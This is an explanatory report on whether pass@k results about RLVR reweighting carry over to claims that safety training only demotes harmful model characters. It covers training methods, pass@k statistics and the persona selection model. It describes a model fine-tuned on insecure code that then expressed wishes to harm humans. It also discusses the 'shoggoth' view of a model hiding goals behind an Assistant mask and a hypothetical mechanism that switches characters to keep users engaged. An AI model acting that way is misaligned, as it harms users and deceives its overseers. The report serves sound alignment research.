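# Whether pass@k results about reasoning carry over to the characters and dispositions of language models

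## How language models are trained and what pass@k measures

A language model is a program that continues text, and developers turn it into an assistant by training it further. Experiments on mathematics and coding problems suggest that one common kind of further training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce. Does training an assistant to be honest and harmless likewise leave the dishonest and harmful characters in place and only make them rarer?

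This matters because a harmful character that training has only made less likely may return under an unusual prompt or after later training on other data. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a family of experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code, after which it expressed a wish to harm humans. Part of the dispute is whether such a model has recovered an old character or picked up a new one.

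### Pretraining and the base model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer takes a very large collection of text, such as books, news articles, code and forum threads, and adjusts the model's parameters so that, given the beginning of any document, the model assigns high probability to what comes next. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Two runs on the same prompt will therefore usually produce different texts, and pass@k depends on this variation.

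A *base model* is a language model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant. It continues the text it is given, so it answers a question only where an answer is a likely continuation. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a prompt asking for the capital of France, which a base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. He also shows an actual output from Llama 3.1 405B Base, which was given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, some dated events and stray web metadata. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

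The text in the collection comes from people who differ in almost every way, and predicting it well means predicting what each of them would write. Marks and colleagues illustrate this with a story completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. A plausible continuation depends on what David wants and what Linda does not know, just as continuing a politician's speech or a quarrel on a forum depends on what the people involved want and know. A base model can also act as a helpful assistant. In 2021, researchers obtained a rudimentary one without further training by putting fourteen sample conversations before the user's request.

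### Three kinds of post-training

*Post-training* is all training after pretraining. It has three main forms, and one prompt from Lambert's book can illustrate all of them: "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The answer is 77.

In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), a person or another model writes a good answer, which here would list the eight primes and add them up to get 77. Training then raises the probability of that answer token by token, as in pretraining. The answer may contain steps that the model would almost never have produced by itself.

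*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) doesn't need a written solution for the model to imitate. The model generates a batch of its own answers, say sixteen. A checking program extracts the final number from each and assigns a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. Training then raises the probability of the rewarded answers and lowers that of the rest. For code, unit tests check the answers. A faulty derivation that reaches 77 by luck gets the full reward. If none of the sixteen answers is right, the rewards are all equal and training has no answer to favour. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the usual algorithms learn only from samples the current model generates. The way RLVR works therefore gives reason to suspect that it stays close to what the base model can already do.

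*Preference training* uses judgments about which answer is better. Suppose one answer is the bare number 77 and another shows the working. A judge, human or machine, picks the second. In the version known as RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers collect many such pairs and fit a reward model, which assigns each answer a score r such that the probability of the judge preferring answer A to answer B is

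1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Lambert points out that the preferred answer need not be correct. An answer that omits the 2 and arrives at 75 can be preferred to one that arrives at 12.

Reinforcement learning of either kind may include a *KL penalty*, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the one training started from. Weighting this penalty more heavily keeps the model closer to the reference model but leaves less room to increase reward.

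Developers combine these methods. The Tülu 3 recipe used about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, then RLVR on roughly ten thousand prompts. Recipes in 2026 are heavier, and several train separate specialist models and then merge their skills into one. Lambert has long described post-training as drawing out what the base model already contains, but he now expects that view to hold only for lighter recipes. He also reports that Anthropic's Amanda Askell described a procedure for training character in which the model writes queries relevant to a chosen trait, generates responses, and ranks them by how well they fit the trait. This is preference training with the model as judge, whereas the reasoning experiments are mainly about RLVR.

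### pass@k for one problem and for many

Suppose each answer a model gives to some problem is correct with probability p. One answer fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent answers all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them is correct is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p = 0.01, pass@1 is 1%. The chance of failing 256 times in a row is 0.99^256, or about 0.08, so pass@256 is about 92%. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) contrasts this case with p = 0.0001, where pass@256 is only 2.5%. The table also includes success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, which *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports for one model on three programming problems.

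| Success rate p | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 84% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 92% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 5% | 72% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 2.5% |

Because a benchmark score averages this quantity over problems, two models can switch rank as k grows. For example, a trained model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half scores 50% at every k. A base model that has a 20% chance of solving each problem on any attempt scores 20% at k = 1, 49% at k = 3, 59% at k = 4 and over 99% at k = 25. This reversal, where the trained model leads at small k and the base model leads at large k, is called a *crossover*.

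In practice p is unknown. The obvious method is to draw k answers per problem and see whether any is right, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of answers, count the c correct ones and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 3 it is 56/120, and the estimate is 0.53. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 straight into the first formula gives 0.49. That shortcut is biased: (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, so errors in the observed rate do not cancel, and the result comes out too low on average. Chen and colleagues used n = 200 for k up to 100.

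The estimator assumes that each of the n answers is an independent draw from the model for the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that violate this assumption by counting the test cases inside one submission as separate attempts. A pass@k score depends on both the model and its sampling settings, above all temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100, since variety helps only when there are many attempts.

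### What a large k is meant to reveal

Yue and colleagues treat pass@1 as a model's average behaviour and pass@k at large k as the boundary of what it can solve. Chen and colleagues measured both on 164 programming problems, using a version of Codex, an early code-writing model, that they had tuned on correct standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample each, and with 100 samples per problem it produced at least one passing program for 77.5%. When they picked one of the 100 samples without the unit tests, by choosing the one with the highest average token log-probability, the figure was 44.5%. They therefore describe pass@k as the best of k samples as picked by an oracle that knows the tests.

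Treating pass@k at large k as a measure of ability raises two problems. First, a model can reach the right answer to a math problem through bad reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand on grade-school problems that the base model answered correctly in more than 0% but less than 5% of attempts. Of 25 such problems, 24 had at least one answer with valid reasoning. Second, with an astronomically large k, even tokens drawn uniformly at random would eventually spell out a correct solution. Saying that a model "can solve" a problem is therefore only meaningful for a given number of samples, and Yue and colleagues base their case on realistic numbers, such as 128 or 1,024.

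The same problem affects the word *support*, which strictly means the set of outputs to which a model gives nonzero probability. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Invisible Leash* that the function that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero, so every finite text is in the support of every model unless the sampling rules exclude some tokens. In this strict sense, all training is *reweighting*, meaning that it changes the probabilities of outputs the model could already produce and adds no new ones. Because this holds for any kind of training, it is not a finding about RLVR in particular.

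In practice, a solution is within a model's support only if it is probable enough for sampling to find. Wu and colleagues count a question as within a model's empirical support if at least one of n sampled answers passes the check. A question with a success rate far below 1/n will rarely be counted. Even 1,024 failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 0.3%. Training can also make a solution common when its probability was previously negligible, and that solution is new in practice, though not in the strict sense. A claim that training "adds nothing new" can be tested only if it specifies the number of samples.

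*Coverage* is how much of a target set a model reaches within a given number of samples. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) uses the term for the fraction of problems that at least one sample solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software issues to fix, one model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250. The target set could also consist of characters, though no unit test exists to check whether a sample expresses one of them.

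### Character, disposition and single acts

A *character*, or persona, is a coherent pattern of traits, goals and manner that a model can enact in text. David in the story and the helpful assistant are both examples. Some philosophers use the word more strictly. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, requires a stable, integrated organisation of emotional dispositions, and argues that outputs an evaluator approves of are not enough to establish it. The weaker sense fits this report better because the question is about characters that a base model can play without being settled in any of them.

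A *disposition* is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, including ones not yet met. The standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) is a glass, which is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. A carefully packed glass will survive a blow, but many philosophers say that it is still fragile and that the packing only masks this. Others reply that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. The claim that safety training demotes harmful characters without removing them likens the trained model to a packed glass. The entry also describes a styrofoam dish that is not fragile but would break if struck, because someone within earshot hates styrofoam and would tear it apart. An even-tempered model that writes threats because the prompt asked for a villain is perhaps more like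 the dish.

One act is weak evidence of a disposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Virtue Ethics*, an honest person also chooses honest friends where possible and dislikes seeing deceit succeed, and it is reckless to attribute such a trait to someone on the basis of one action or even a series of similar ones. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) applies a similar standard to models, under which a measured profile describes the model only if it reappears across different questions, framings and tasks. Otherwise, the profile may reflect a habit such as agreeing with whatever a questionnaire says.

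The same data can reflect both the character a model is enacting and its lasting dispositions. *EigenBench* (2025) scored five models under five prompts each, one neutral and four requesting a utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic or corporate persona. The prompt accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the underlying model for 21%. The model's share is evidence of dispositions, since it persisted whichever persona the prompt requested.

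Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, measured dispositions more directly, using about 2,300 everyday dilemmas on which a user might seek advice. They sampled 20 responses to each and recorded the share that recommended, for instance, the impulsive course over the cautious one. The models' descriptions of themselves did not reliably match their advice. They frequently endorsed thinking before acting, but then often recommended acting on impulse. The measure is a rate over many situations. A model that gives impulsive advice in one of 20 samples scores 5% on that dilemma, while pass@20 would count the same samples as a success.

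## What pass@k experiments have shown about reasoning

The first premise of the inference about character comes from work on mathematics and coding, where RLVR seems to make a model's existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Yue and colleagues published the best-known evidence for this premise in 2025. But other teams have since found training recipes that produce models able to solve problems the starting model never solved. Many of the published crossovers, where the starting model overtakes the trained one as k grows, are also too small to distinguish from noise.

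### The evidence for reweighting

Yue and colleagues compared publicly available models before and after RLVR. For mathematics they mainly used Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (7B, 14B and 32B). The SimpleRL-Zoo project had trained each of them with a reward for correct final answers. The six test sets ranged from grade-school word problems to AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems. The team also tested coding models and models that solve mathematics problems with images, though those starting models had already had some fine-tuning.

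Across the experiments, trained models generally led at k = 1, and the starting models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32B base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, models trained with two other recipes led their base models by up to 30 points at k = 1 but fell behind as k increased.

The trained models solved almost no problems that their starting models had not. The 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a run of about 50 coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not.

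Yue and colleagues also checked whether the trained model's solutions were ones the base model might have written. They used perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a model. For an answer of T tokens it is

exp(−(1/T) × the sum of the log probabilities of the tokens),

so a perplexity of 2 corresponds to a typical token probability of one half. They took 16 of the trained model's answers to each of two AIME problems. The base model's perplexity on these answers fell in the lower part of the range for its own answers, which means that they were typical of what it tends to write.

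This evidence is weaker than it looks. It covers only two problems, and perplexity averages over all tokens, an average that can hide a single decisive step. If one token in a 1,000-token solution has a probability of 1 in 10,000, it raises the perplexity by less than 1%, yet the base model would almost never produce it.

Coverage also tended to shrink as training went on. In one run, pass@1 on held-out problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3% over 450 training steps, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Adding a KL penalty, which might be expected to protect the base model's rarer solutions, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's did not bring its coverage up to the base model's level.

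Yue and colleagues also trained the 7B model with each of six reinforcement learning algorithms. On the MATH500 benchmark, however, all six versions scored slightly higher than the base model at k = 256. The version trained longest lost this lead by step 300. The narrowing therefore depends on the test set and how long training lasts.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5B base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, but that the trained version got right. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. However, its average success rate on a single sampled answer was already 23.5%, so these problems were not hard for it, and the result is little evidence about problems at the edge of its ability.

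The same team examined a similar model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into many features, few of which are active at once. RLVR had mostly strengthened features related to layout, such as breaks between steps and the markers around a final answer. Adding those features to the untrained model's activations raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the RLVR model. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. Part of the apparent improvement in reasoning early in training therefore comes from presenting answers where the checker can find them. But after 2,000 more training steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

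### Why rare solutions disappear, and how training can reach new ones

RLVR trains a model on small groups of its answers, often eight per problem. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of these groups contain no correct answer, and if it solves the problem 0.2% of the time, 98% do. GRPO, the most common RLVR algorithm, scores each answer relative to its group's average, so a group with no correct answers provides no training signal. Meanwhile, updates on other problems change the same parameters and can make the correct answer even less likely.

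Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that coverage shrinks because the model is trained on finite samples, before rare solutions have turned up often enough to be reinforced. With unlimited samples and a KL penalty, the ideal result of training would be a higher probability of correct answers on every problem the base model can solve at all.

If this is right, a training recipe that supplies some signal on problems where every attempt fails might get further. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RL Grokking Recipe*, using puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the factories so that the pretraining data could not contain solutions written in it. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept every robot whose tape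 contains a certain colour sequence.

The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, scored 0% on this family at pass@128. Ordinary GRPO made no progress, as expected from the argument about groups. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This provided a training signal, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no program passing every test. They then rewarded only fully correct programs. For roughly 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed. The success rate then rose sharply, and the final model solved all of the test puzzles.

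This is the clearest counterexample to the view that RLVR only reorders. Like every model, the starting model gave nonzero probability to a correct program, but nobody could have found one with a realistic number of samples. The recipe failed on a harder family of problems, where the partial reward rose a little but the share of fully correct programs stayed at zero throughout. Practice on related puzzles could replace the partial reward, but only when those puzzles also involved recognising patterns. Equally difficult puzzles about reading colours as numbers did not help. The starting model had also already been post-trained, so the experiment shows what RLVR can add to an instruction-following model, but does not directly show what it can add to a base model.

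Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, varied the problems used for training. They sampled eight answers to each problem from a 7B model. A problem with even one success in eight has an estimated pass@256 of practically 100%, so more training on it cannot raise pass@256 but can still make the model's answers more uniform. They therefore trained a version only on problems that the model failed all eight times. Since every sampled answer to such a problem is wrong, the updates can only make wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else. Pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes could produce progressively larger declines.

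The resulting method gives most of the weight to unsolved problems. On AIME 2025 it reached 63.3% at k = 256, compared with 53.3% for the base model and 46.7% for GRPO. That benchmark has only 30 problems, so the lead over the base model is three problems. On two larger benchmarks the method only matched the base model, while a standard reinforcement learning baseline lost eight to ten points. These results are stronger evidence that training can avoid losing coverage than that it can increase coverage.

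They also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and found that some became solvable during ordinary RLVR. Over the same period, a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. A fall in pass@256 therefore does not show that training added nothing.

Training for longer is another proposed remedy. In 2025, Liu, Diao and colleagues released ProRL, a 1.5B model trained with much more reinforcement learning than usual. According to Sun and colleagues, it widened coverage on puzzles its starting model did poorly on, which involved two-dimensional shapes formed from letters. Its results on competition mathematics, described below, are less favourable.

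Pass@k results may also differ for agents, which are models that act in several steps and use tools. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7B model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence because the second query depended on the first result. For instance, an agent must find out who directed a film before it can look up the director's nationality. If each attempt includes only one search, more attempts cannot make up for the missing second search.

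The usual pattern was reversed on these questions. At k = 1 the trained agent scored 33.5%, slightly below the starting model's 36.3%, but it pulled ahead from about k = 4. At k = 64 it had solved 81 of 100 questions, and the starting model had solved 77. On mathematics problems without the tool, both solved 84.

Five questions gained and one lost is weak evidence. If each of those six changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. A question that the starting model answers correctly 1% of the time also has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 tries, so the starting model may already have been able to solve some of the five gained questions. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to reweighting, in which training shifted probability toward existing search strategies that more often led to a correct answer. Reweighting can widen measured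 coverage as well as narrow it, since a solution too rare to appear in 64 samples can become common enough to appear.

### When a crossover is real

Two pass@k curves may appear to cross on a graph only because of sampling error. The estimates at k = 50 and k = 51 come from the same sampled answers and are wrong in the same direction, so a long stretch where the difference between the curves is below zero may reflect a single error. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) introduces a test that accounts for this.

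For each problem, the test subtracts the starting model's pass@k from the trained model's. It averages these differences at each k to get a curve, D(k). It then multiplies each problem's deviation from the average by a random number, using the same number at every k, and repeats this thousands of times to estimate how far the whole curve would move with a different set of problems. This gives a band that should contain the entire true curve 95% of the time. The test counts a crossover as real only if the band is entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at some larger k.

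Yang applied the test to nine public RLVR models on a shared pool of 1,000 mathematics problems, with limits of about 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Six of the nine curves visibly crossed, but only the 7B model from SimpleRL-Zoo passed the test. Its band dipped below zero from k = 114, by less than a tenth of a percentage point. After correction for the added chance of a false alarm when testing nine models, none passed. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine as evidence, including the SimpleRL-Zoo 7B model.

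This leaves those crossovers unproven but not refuted. Yang estimates that with 1,000 problems and 256 answers to each, the test would detect a loss as small as ProRL's only 21% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take 8,000 problems. Drawing more answers per problem helps much less, because the loss comes from a few problems, and a small set may by chance include too few or too many of them.

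Token limits turned out to matter as much as sample size. An answer that hits the limit before reaching a conclusion counts as wrong, and the starting model often writes longer answers than the trained one. Yang tested DeepScaleR, a 1.5B mathematics model, on the same 1,000 problems at three limits:

- At 8,000 tokens, the limit cut off 30.6% of the starting model's answers and 12.2% of DeepScaleR's. DeepScaleR stayed ahead at every k up to 64.
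- At 16,000 tokens, the curves crossed, but the crossover did not pass the test.
- At 32,000 tokens, the limit cut off only 5.6% and 0.4% of answers, and the crossover passed.

The tight limit had hidden a real crossover by lowering the starting model's scores. In coding tests, a tight limit instead hurt the trained models. With only 2,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and ProRL both fell behind their starting model at every k. With 8,000 tokens, they led at k = 1, and the data did not support any loss. A report that a crossover did or did not occur therefore means little without the token limit and the share of answers it cut off.

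For a cleaner comparison, Yang assembled 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data, set the limit at 32,000 tokens and drew 128 answers per problem from each model. At k = 128, the difference in coverage is the number of problems that only the trained model solved minus the number that only the starting model solved, divided by 1,060. The last column of the table is calculated this way.

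| Trained model | Starting pass@1 | Trained pass@1 | Difference at k = 128 (points) | Solved only by starting model | Solved only by trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 60% | 68% | −2.0 | 33 | 12 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 60% | 72% | −2.1 | 33 | 11 |
| AceReason-7B | 74% | 80% | +0.8 | 14 | 22 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 74% | 78% | −0.1 | 22 | 21 |

Both 1.5B models have a crossover that passes the test, with the loss beginning somewhere between about k = 11 and k = 63. Neither 7B model shows a supported loss. Four models are too few to tell whether size or the training recipe explains the difference. Before RLVR, all four had already been trained to imitate the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, so the results show the effect of RLVR after imitation, not its effect on a base model in the strict sense.

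The table shows both gains and losses for every model. Even ProRL, which falls behind overall, solved 11 problems that its starting model failed 128 times. Some of these gains and some of the losses may be luck, for the reason given above about questions with a 1% success rate.

### What imitation does to coverage

SFT, unlike RLVR, can train a model on answers it did not produce itself. Yue and colleagues therefore compared RLVR with distillation, a form of SFT in which a model imitates the solutions of a stronger "teacher" model. The pass@k curve of a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed clearly above that of its base model, while the RLVR version of the same base model was again ahead of it only at small k. They conclude that distillation can bring in new patterns of reasoning from the teacher.

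Yang ran a more tightly controlled comparison, without a stronger model as teacher. Starting from one 1.5B base model, Yang trained four versions with GRPO and one with SFT on 1,405 reference solutions, then tested them on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts on the hard ones. One GRPO version gained 23 points at k = 1, and the SFT version gained 12. All four GRPO versions fell below the base model at around k = 200 and were still 10 to 17 problems behind at k = 4,096, although only one of the four crossovers passed the strict test. The SFT version was ahead of the base model at every k and had solved 24 more problems at k = 4,096.

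A small amount of imitation can also make later reinforcement learning more productive. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), each round began by sampling 256 attempts per problem to find the problems the model could barely solve or not solve at all. The model imitated a teacher's solutions to 20 of these before GRPO resumed. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose 9.8 points over three rounds, but fell 0.5 points with RLVR alone.

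Imitation can narrow coverage too. Zhai and colleagues trained a second search agent on the same 200 problems as the first, but had it imitate expert searches constructed from the annotated evidence for each question. On questions that needed two dependent searches, it solved 73 of 100 at k = 64, while the starting model solved 77. It produced about 15 different search sequences in 64 attempts at a question, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 for the reinforcement-trained agent. Yang's SFT model, by contrast, kept more variety than the GRPO versions. The effect of imitation on coverage thus depends on the examples. Since post-training usually includes SFT, a result about RLVR alone cannot establish what post-training as a whole can add or remove.

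### Two problems that start alike

Yang shows that a problem's base success rate does not determine the outcome of RLVR. This counts against the simple explanation of crossovers, that RLVR makes easy problems easier and hard problems harder. Zhou's model is an example of that explanation. In it, training settles on the correct answer if the base success rate is above some threshold, and on a wrong answer if it is below.

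ProRL's starting model solved two of the AIME 2024 problems 14 times each in 128 attempts (10.9%). After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times in 128 attempts and never solved the other. When Yang split ProRL's answers to each problem into two halves of 64, ProRL had solved the first problem 53 times in one half and 52 times in the other, and had never solved the second in either half, so the difference was not luck in sampling.

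These two problems alone are enough to produce a crossover. Their average pass@1 rises from 11% to 41%. But at large k the starting model solves both problems, while ProRL solves only one, so ProRL's pass@k can never exceed 50%. At these success rates, the starting model's pass@k overtakes ProRL's at k = 6.

The arithmetic holds generally because the function 1 − (1 − q)^k flattens out as q grows. For k of 2 or more, raising one problem's success rate far above the average adds less to pass@k than lowering another's to zero takes away. Training can therefore raise the average success rate on hard problems and still reduce coverage, if the success rates spread out enough. Yang finds that this happens. Replacing the fitted success rates after training with their average for problems of equal starting difficulty removes ProRL's crossover and moves DeepScaleR's from k = 23 to k = 51.

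The losses come from a small group of problems that the starting model solved at least once and the trained model never did. These problems make up 2 to 3% of the total for the models whose pass@k curves cross, and 33 of the 1,060 fresh problems for each of the two 1.5B models. Some of these losses are due to chance. If a model solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average, it will fail all of the next 128 about 37% of the time, even if training has changed nothing. But chance cannot explain a fall from 14 successes to none.

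Yang found that the trained models had settled on a particular wrong answer to these problems. On the fresh problems, the most common wrong answer accounted for 51 to 58% of responses, compared with 32% on other hard problems. In half the cases, it was also the starting model's most common wrong answer. Token limits and formatting errors did not explain the failures, since more than 99% of the answers ended normally with a readable result, and the checker had not missed any correct ones. Yang explains the split between problems of equal difficulty by arguing that training amplifies a mistake more easily when the starting model's errors are concentrated on one answer than when they are scattered over many.

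The correct answer to one olympiad problem is 179/250, and finding it requires noticing that certain regions overlap. In the reasoning that Yang quotes, the trained model identifies the overlap, but then writes that its initial calculation was perhaps correct and returns to 89/125, the answer it gave in 125 of 128 attempts.

To test whether ProRL's errors came from how it began, Yang took nine problems it had failed to solve under heavy sampling, gave it the opening of a correct solution written by the starting model, and let it continue. With up to 128 tokens of the solution, ProRL never reached the right answer. With 512 tokens it succeeded in 2 of 288 attempts, and with 2,048 tokens in 6 of 256. Even with 4,096 tokens, nearly the whole solution, it succeeded in only 44 of 256 attempts (17%) and failed every attempt on five of the problems. Nine problems are a small sample, but on these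 ProRL's wrong answers did not depend on a bad start.

### How much the premise can bear

RLVR with an all-or-nothing reward mostly reweights the starting model's behavior, so the trained model does more often what the starting model did sometimes. This pattern has been found with common recipes on small open models, mostly in mathematics, and does not always hold for reinforcement learning. With a partial reward, a model went from solving none of one family of puzzles to solving all of them, and a few worked examples from a teacher widened coverage where RLVR alone did not.

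The premise is an even weaker reason to think that whatever training makes less likely remains within reach. In an earlier round of tests at 16,000 tokens, Yang found 22 problems that ProRL's starting model solved and ProRL did not. ProRL then made a total of 4,352 attempts at each. It never solved 13 of them, which puts its success rate on each of those 13 below about 0.07%, at 95% confidence. Their solutions are still in the model's support in the strict sense that their probability is above zero, but ordinary sampling is very unlikely to produce them.

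The reward would have favoured every one of those solutions, but they became vanishingly rare as a side effect of training on other answers. If training can do this to behaviour it rewards, the reasoning results give no grounds for assuming that behaviour it penalises must survive at a noticeable rate. Nor do they show that such behaviour is beyond recovery, since a long enough piece of the correct solution sometimes brought the right answer back. Experiments on character training itself are needed to find out how rare it makes an unwanted character and what brings that character back.

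## The argument from reasoning to character, step by step

A character is not a solution to a mathematics problem, so anyone who moves from the sampling experiments to a claim about character needs further premises. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. On problems with checkable answers, reinforcement learning mostly raises the probability of solutions that the base model could already produce.
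2. It does so because all post-training reweights what the model learned in pretraining.
3. In pretraining, the model learned many characters, including dishonest and harmful ones.
4. Safety and character training are forms of post-training, so they reweight these characters.
5. Reweighting never turns a positive probability into zero.

Conclusion: safety and character training make unwanted characters less likely but never remove them.

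The first premise is roughly right for common RLVR recipes on small models, with known exceptions. The second premise extends the first to all post-training, but imitation, such as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), can affect coverage differently. Wu and colleagues trained the same 7B base model on the same dataset in two ways. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts on four of six benchmarks, while SFT reduced it on none.

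### The persona selection model

The most developed case for the third and fourth premises is the persona selection model, a theory that Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026. According to the theory, pretraining teaches a model a distribution over characters, including many hypotheses about whether the "Assistant", the character who answers the user, is helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training then uses the training examples as evidence, shifting weight towards hypotheses under which the Assistant would have given the trained answer. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the conversation so far affect which version of the Assistant appears. Under this theory, the way to predict what an AI assistant will do is to ask what this character would do.

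Much of the theory's support comes from the way training on one thing changes behaviour elsewhere, and the theory doesn't depend on pass@k. For example, a model trained to use archaic bird names also gave the number of US states as 38. The theory's explanation is that someone who uses such names probably lives in the nineteenth century.

The theory also allows post-training to add something new. No character in the pretraining text knows the syntax that Anthropic's models use to call tools, so post-training has to teach it. Marks and colleagues describe this as the model learning that the Assistant knows the syntax. A commenter on their post objected that such an Assistant seems to go from zero probability to a positive one, rather than being an existing character that became more likely. The commenter also asked why a character could gain new abilities in post-training but not new propensities.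 This is a problem for anyone who uses the theory to argue that training only reorders existing characters, because post-training might add motives as well as skills.

Another commenter questioned whether the theory makes firm predictions. According to the theory, training on insecure code made the model malicious because malicious people write such code. But most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so the theory could also have explained a model that stayed benign. The reply was that the training examples looked worse than ordinary carelessness, since about a sixth of them inserted, unasked, a command that gives every user full access to a file. The theory also predicts only that malice becomes more common than it was before, and it remains rare even after such training. This answers the objection for this experiment, but people can still disagree about what sort of person would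 write a given example, and the commenter was right that predictions recorded in advance would be a better test.

Marks and colleagues also leave open whether the Assistant explains everything an AI assistant does. On what they call the operating system view, the model is a neutral simulator, and only the characters it simulates pursue goals. On the shoggoth view, the model has goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. An intermediate possibility is that post-training builds a simple mechanism for switching characters. For example, if developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to change character whenever a user loses interest. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters had that goal. A complete list of the base model's characters would not include this mechanism.

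### Elicitation and conditioning

Marks and colleagues discuss the second premise under the name "post-training as elicitation", using code as their example. A base model trained on good and bad code can write both, but it often writes bad code because that is often the more likely continuation. Post-training brings out the better code without teaching it from scratch.

Marks and colleagues say it is "very poorly understood" how far elicitation describes post-training in general, and they cite evidence on both sides. Guo and colleagues found in 2025 that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data. In the same year, Donoway and colleagues found that small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire the ability from scratch. Reinforcement learning has also produced strong play in chess, shogi and Go from random starting parameters, with no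 human games to imitate, so it can create goal-directed behaviour without any characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues therefore expect that elicitation may describe post-training less well as post-training grows. But post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they had not noticed the persona selection model predicting behaviour any less well.

They give a second reason to expect post-training to reuse characters. A pretrained model can already simulate people who pursue goals in varied circumstances, and adapting this ability fits the training data more easily than building a new one. They compare this reuse to evolution adapting one ancestral forelimb for different vertebrates. The argument supports the claim that post-training reuses characters, but not that it preserves them, since a forelimb that evolves into a wing no longer works as a leg.

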